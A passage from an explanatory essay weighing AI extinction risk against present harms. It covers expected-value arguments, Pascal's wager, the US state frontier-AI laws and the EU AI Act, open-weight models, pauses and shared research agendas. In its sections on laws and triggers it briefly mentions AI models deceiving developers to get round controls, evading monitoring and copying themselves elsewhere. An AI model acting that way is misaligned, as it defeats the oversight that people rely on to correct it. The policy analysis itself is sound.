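| 0.001 percentage points | 0.1 in 100 million | 8 |

Someone who believes the first row should put extinction far ahead of present harms, and someone who believes the last row should do the opposite. Nobody can measure which row is right, because extinction can happen only once and there is no record of how often it happens with or without such a programme. Researchers can measure whether a new tool catches more deceptive behaviour in a model, but to turn that into a probability of extinction, they would have to guess whether anyone will build a dangerous system, whether its developer will use the tool, and whether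 another safeguard would have worked anyway.

Asking experts doesn't remove the difficulty. In his 2023 interview with someone from the AI safety side, Richards imagined a palaeontologist who has almost no evidence about a dinosaur's colour, so she polls her colleagues. The result would look scientific, but she still wouldn't know the colour.

Money meant to reduce the risk may instead increase it, for example by helping another company join the race. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 10 million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it lowers the risk by 2 in 100 million, which is equivalent to saving 160 lives, more than the spending on present harms would save. But these chances are guesses, and changing them by five percentage points, to 55% and 45%, reduces the figure to 80 lives, fewer than the spending on present harms would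 save.

The figure for present harms is uncertain too, because someone has to decide how many wrongly refused mortgages are as bad as one death. But researchers can count refused mortgages before and after a reform, so they can find out if a project has failed. Counting future generations would favour work on extinction, because including 72 billion people not yet born lowers the required cut in extinction risk to 0.125 in 100 million. The funder still wouldn't know whether the grant achieved that cut.

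A funder may still have reason to give some money to work on extinction risk. The first few projects in a field are often better than the hundredth, so splitting the money can be wiser than spending it all on one option in the table. The uncertainty is also a reason to prefer projects with intermediate results that outsiders can check, such as whether investigators can find a harmful goal that someone has deliberately trained into a model.

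### Pascal's wager and the low bar

Richards and colleagues think arguments for making extinction a priority resemble Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is eternal damnation. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. They object that this ends reasoned debate. A person who accepted the wager at face value would become a monk and neglect family, community and politics.

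The calculation above uses a finite loss of 8 billion lives, not the infinite losses that they rightly reject, and spending on present harms can be the better choice, as it is in the last row. A figure as small as 1.25 in 100 million doesn't make the reasoning Pascalian either. Inspecting one bolt on an aircraft barely changes the chance of a crash, but airlines are right to pay for thousands of inspections that together make flying much safer.

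Richards and colleagues also ask why anyone who finds the danger plausible doesn't want to stop all AI research at once, or even bomb data centres. They suspect most AI researchers would reject such measures, and infer that these researchers consider extinction a distant likelihood. The inference is weak. A researcher who put the risk at 10% could still oppose bombing data centres, because it would kill people and might start a war without stopping the research for long.

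Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, worries about the opposite mistake of dismissing a disaster because it seems unlikely. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the seals in its booster rockets. Managers had overruled engineers who warned against launching in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated it at about 1 in 100. Price argues that when wrongly ignoring a warning would do far more harm than wrongly heeding it, people who want to dismiss the warning should carry the heavier burden of proof.

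Price also answers an objection close to that of Richards and colleagues. In "Pascal's mugging", somebody gets their way by describing an enormous harm with a tiny probability. If tiny probabilities always mattered, NASA could never launch anything. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable in general, but replies that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny and that leading scientists in the field are among those raising the concern. His reply depends on those estimates, and Richards doubts that anyone has the evidence to make them.

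Part of the disagreement disappears once the cost and effectiveness of a particular precaution come into it. Let p be the probability of the disaster, L the loss if it happens, C the cost of the precaution and f the fraction of the risk that the precaution removes. The precaution is worth taking if p × f × L is greater than C, which means:

p > C / (f × L)

Suppose a precaution means losing the equivalent of 8,000 lives, and L is 8 billion lives. If the precaution removes the whole risk, it is worth taking when the risk is above 1 in a million. If it removes a thousandth of the risk, the risk must be above 1 in 1,000. If it doesn't reduce the risk at all, it isn't worth taking, however high the risk is.

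Price is right that the bar for action falls as the possible loss grows, but Richards and colleagues are also right that a terrible outcome doesn't justify every response. A government could therefore conclude that the same estimate of the danger justifies a law on reporting incidents, which is inexpensive to implement, but not a ban on training large models, which would cost far more and might fail.

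### Measures that serve both concerns

Some measures help with present harms as well as with extinction risk, so people can support them without agreeing on how likely extinction is. The main ones are incident reporting, independent audits, whistleblower protection, better security, and liability for damage. Three American states and the European Union have put several of these into law.

| Law | When the duties begin | Ordinary deadline for reporting a serious incident | Regular independent audit |
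|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Reports required | Every year |
| European Union, AI Act rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2025 | "Without undue delay" | Not required, but the European Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a model |

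California's law also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and protect whistleblowers, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes. New York's law sets a stricter deadline for reporting incidents. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains that the 72-hour reporting period starts when a company establishes that an incident has happened, or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one has. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must tell the police or another public safety body within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents.

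New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January. Every three months, they will also have to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This is close to the monitoring that the checkpoints argument calls for, and it fills an important gap, because the Hugging Face attack began inside a developer rather than with a released product. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) adds that the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

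Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard in practice because frontier developers operate nationwide.

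The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It gives the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026.

A measure that could address both catastrophic risk and present harms may, as enacted, address mainly one of them. The text of SB 315 published by the Illinois General Assembly defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A hiring program that wrongly rejects a million applicants doesn't meet that definition, and neither does a wave of small frauds. Campaigners against present harms would gain much more from these laws if the reporting system also accepted less dramatic cases.

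The definitions may also exclude events that people worried about takeover most want to hear about. In California, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack injured nobody. A similar attack might still qualify under another part of the definition, which covers models that deceive their developers to get round controls, but a company's lawyers could argue otherwise. A law meant to give early warning should clearly cover near misses.

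Whistleblower protection has fewer such limits. An employee may know that a company has hidden evidence of bias, or that managers ignored an alert about an AI agent, and outsiders may have no other way to find out. Security is similarly useful. New York requires large developers to explain how they protect the weights of unreleased models. Preventing theft keeps a model from fraudsters and from people who want help with a weapon, and stronger security also makes it harder for a system to copy itself elsewhere.

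Liability works better for ordinary harms than for extreme ones. If a company has to compensate everyone its lending model treats unfairly, it has a reason to test the model. But no court could make a company pay for extinction, and the damages for a disaster that killed a million people might exceed everything the company owned. Liability can reduce extreme risks only indirectly, by making smaller failures expensive.

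The state penalties are too small to have much effect of this kind. Illinois and New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, those maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue. The European Union can fine a developer of general-purpose AI up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the European maximum is $1.5 billion, which is 500 times the larger state fine.

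Whether the state laws survive depends partly on Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan outlined a different version that would let stricter state laws stand. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say that she may proceed without Obernolte, a Republican, now that Democrats have won both houses. President Trump could still veto the bill.

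*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a suggestion by Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, to leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This would be a sensible response to the distraction argument, because a long debate in one legislature doesn't use up another's time. It would fail if the federal law also prevented states from acting on present harms, or if Congress claimed authority over the whole subject and then passed nothing.

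### Measures that divide the camps

Compute thresholds show a mild conflict between addressing existential risk and addressing more immediate harms. New York's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ carry systemic risk. These thresholds are useful to someone worried about superintelligence because they identify the largest models before anyone knows what those models can do. But they offer almost no protection against a biased hiring program or a faulty medical tool, which may need very little computing power.

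Those harms require rules about how people use a system, whatever its size. The AI Act has both such rules and a threshold based on computing power, so a legislature can adopt both, though each takes time to draft and staff to enforce. A threshold becomes less reliable as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing power. Lowering it would catch more of the dangerous models but also burden more small companies and researchers.

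The conflict is sharper over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Richards and colleagues worry that limiting these models would hurt transparency and competition, but a developer can't withdraw weights once it has published them, so shutdown can no longer serve as a checkpoint.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare limits on dangerous models with efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Those efforts took decades of diplomacy, continuing inspections and sometimes military force. They were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. By contrast, the main techniques for building AI are well known, and Narayanan and Kapoor think hostile governments can match the best models within months. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, a government would have to license models, restrict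 open release and limit even paid access over the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that the government's powers would grow with each new model.

Encryption is their example of a government going too far. American officials once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed back doors that would let the state read private messages. Courts and later administrations reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The example shows that a government can greatly underestimate the benefits of a technology it fears. It is less helpful for judging the worst case, since nobody thought that encryption software might act on its own.

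Narayanan and Kapoor say that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would gain little time. But companies are currently free to publish weights, and the gap might be longer if the major countries all restricted publication. Because advanced chips are scarce, a restriction could also be easier to enforce than the comparison with uranium suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor consider American limits on chip exports a modest intervention, but not an effective way to keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

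Delaying release would be a partial compromise. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. A developer could give hospitals and software companies early access to a model that finds security flaws, let them repair their systems, and then publish the weights. That would preserve most of the benefit of openness and reduce the danger from criminals. It would do little to reassure someone who fears that the model itself will escape control, because the developer still couldn't take the weights back after publishing them.

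People disagree most about pausing AI development. Those who expect an AI takeover may want a pause because it would give researchers more time to work on alignment, but it wouldn't help people concerned mainly with present harms, since systems already in use would stay the same. A pause also meets two of Narayanan and Kapoor's three tests for an extraordinary intervention, because it responds to harm that hasn't happened and restricts developers instead of the people who would misuse their products. The third test is whether the government bypasses normal procedures. A pause ordered by the president might do so, but one passed by Congress would not, and so would be easier to justify.

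The voluntary pauses of 2026 have not resolved this dispute, since the companies chose the terms themselves. Some groups now want the government to make these decisions. Lau and colleagues describe a plan from Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, that would require incident reports, create liability rules, and let the government halt deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. Both camps support the first two measures, but many critics of the extinction warning would oppose the third.

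### Joining the research agendas

Attempts to bring the two camps together began before the 2023 statement. In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that the camps seek an "incompletely theorised agreement", the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for when people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, if a law gave independent researchers access to frontier models, one researcher might look for discrimination and another for deception, and neither would have to accept the other's view of what matters most.

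In their 2023 paper on the battle between short- and long-term AI risks, Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher accepted that people will go on disagreeing about probabilities. They wanted people to separate the assessment of a particular risk from the politics of risk, and feared that otherwise society might manage neither short- nor long-term risks. This is good advice for the distraction debate, where people often argue about a company's motives instead of what its models can do. Price likewise argues that the camps should work together because money is scarce and specialists who ignore one another may duplicate work.

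Kasirzadeh and Gyevnar's review of the academic literature, published in 2025 as "AI Safety for Everyone", gives this idea some empirical support, because most of the papers they found dealt with practical problems and few with extinction. Kasirzadeh draws four proposals from it:

- require basic safeguards, such as tests of whether attackers can fool a model, wherever AI affects people's safety or rights
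- set up a confidential database of near misses, like the one in aviation
- fund independent "safety science courts" to audit models and repeat published experiments
- invest in free tools for examining and monitoring models, so that small developers and regulators can use them

The database would probably add most to present knowledge, because companies could report near misses confidentially and avoid embarrassment. Researchers could then learn which faults come before serious failures, such as a wrong diagnosis or an escape from a test.

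Kasirzadeh also sees a political advantage. Societies can agree that financial models should resist manipulation and self-driving cars should obey speed limits, even if they never agree on the probability of extinction. She thinks visible short-term benefits could build lasting support for research on existential risk. That is plausible, though after a few successes governments might also decide that they have dealt with "AI safety" and lose interest in the remaining risks.

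Narayanan and Kapoor propose making society harder to damage instead. They want schools, hospitals, power grid operators and small public agencies to use AI to find their own weaknesses, and they want security experts to be paid for reporting flaws beyond those in technology companies' products. To guard against biological attacks, they propose better screening of synthetic biology orders, tighter tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts try to make something dangerous using AI.

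This programme's advantage is that it doesn't depend on a single barrier. If a cheap new training method let everyone build a powerful model, limits on who may have such models would all fail at once, but a well-defended hospital would still be protected. The programme's weakness is that thousands of organisations have to act, and the least capable often need the most help. Most of the money would have to come from governments that have neglected pandemic preparation for years.

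The shared agenda suggests funding research on methods of detecting manipulation, tools that show how a model reaches its answers, and whether audits actually catch faults. Swoboda and colleagues mention one difference between the agendas. Cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data is important on some views of present harms, but may achieve nothing on some views of existential risk. By contrast, theoretical work on controlling systems far more capable than people offers little to anyone harmed by AI today.

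### Whether shared measures are strong enough

Measures acceptable to everyone suit people who are unsure about an AI takeover much better than people who expect one, who can object that such measures may be too weak for the case they fear. Suppose $1 million spent on present harms alone would save the equivalent of 100 lives. The same sum spent on a shared measure would save 80 from present harms and cut the risk of extinction by 0.5 in 100 million, which is worth another 40, for a total of 120. A sceptic who counts the extinction benefit as zero gives up only 20 lives by supporting the shared measure. But someone who believes that specialised research would cut the risk by 10 in 100 million values that research at 800 lives, and will regard the shared measure as a poor substitute.

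The objection has already come up in Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought an early draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill did too little against the dangers of advanced AI. The state laws are open to the same criticism. Incident reports come only after something has gone wrong. A compliance audit can establish that a company followed its own safety framework, but not that the framework would contain a system more intelligent than the people who wrote it. The European Commission can go further, since the AI Act lets it ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but this would do little once the model had copied itself elsewhere.

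Kasirzadeh hopes that AI standards will tighten step by step, as aircraft standards did, but this assumes there will be enough time for those steps. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, goes further and rejects the claim that controlling AI systems is enough without aligning them. It also objects to calling some risks "speculative" and then giving them low priority. If alignment is necessary, hardened hospitals and fast incident reports can reduce the damage from weaker systems but can't make a superintelligence safe.

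Stronger measures can also do harm. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic interventions designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Strict licensing might leave a few companies in control of the market, with less outside scrutiny and fewer people able to build defences. A government unsure which view is right therefore risks a serious mistake whether or not it takes strong measures.

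Lawmakers could reduce both risks by passing the shared measures now and deciding in advance what would trigger stronger ones. A law might let officials stop the training or deployment of a model if independent testers found that it could evade monitoring, or could improve its successors with little human help. Trahan's revised bill takes a small step in this direction. According to Lau and colleagues, it would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models.

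The main dispute would then be over the trigger. Sceptics would want clear evidence of danger before officials could act, and people who expect a takeover would want a margin for error. Test results would be a better trigger than the number of people killed, because a law triggered by 50 deaths would give no protection against a system whose first serious failure left no chance to intervene. But tests can miss what a deceptive model hides, so the law would also have to fund research on making them reliable, including some of the takeover research that is a low priority under the frailty argument.
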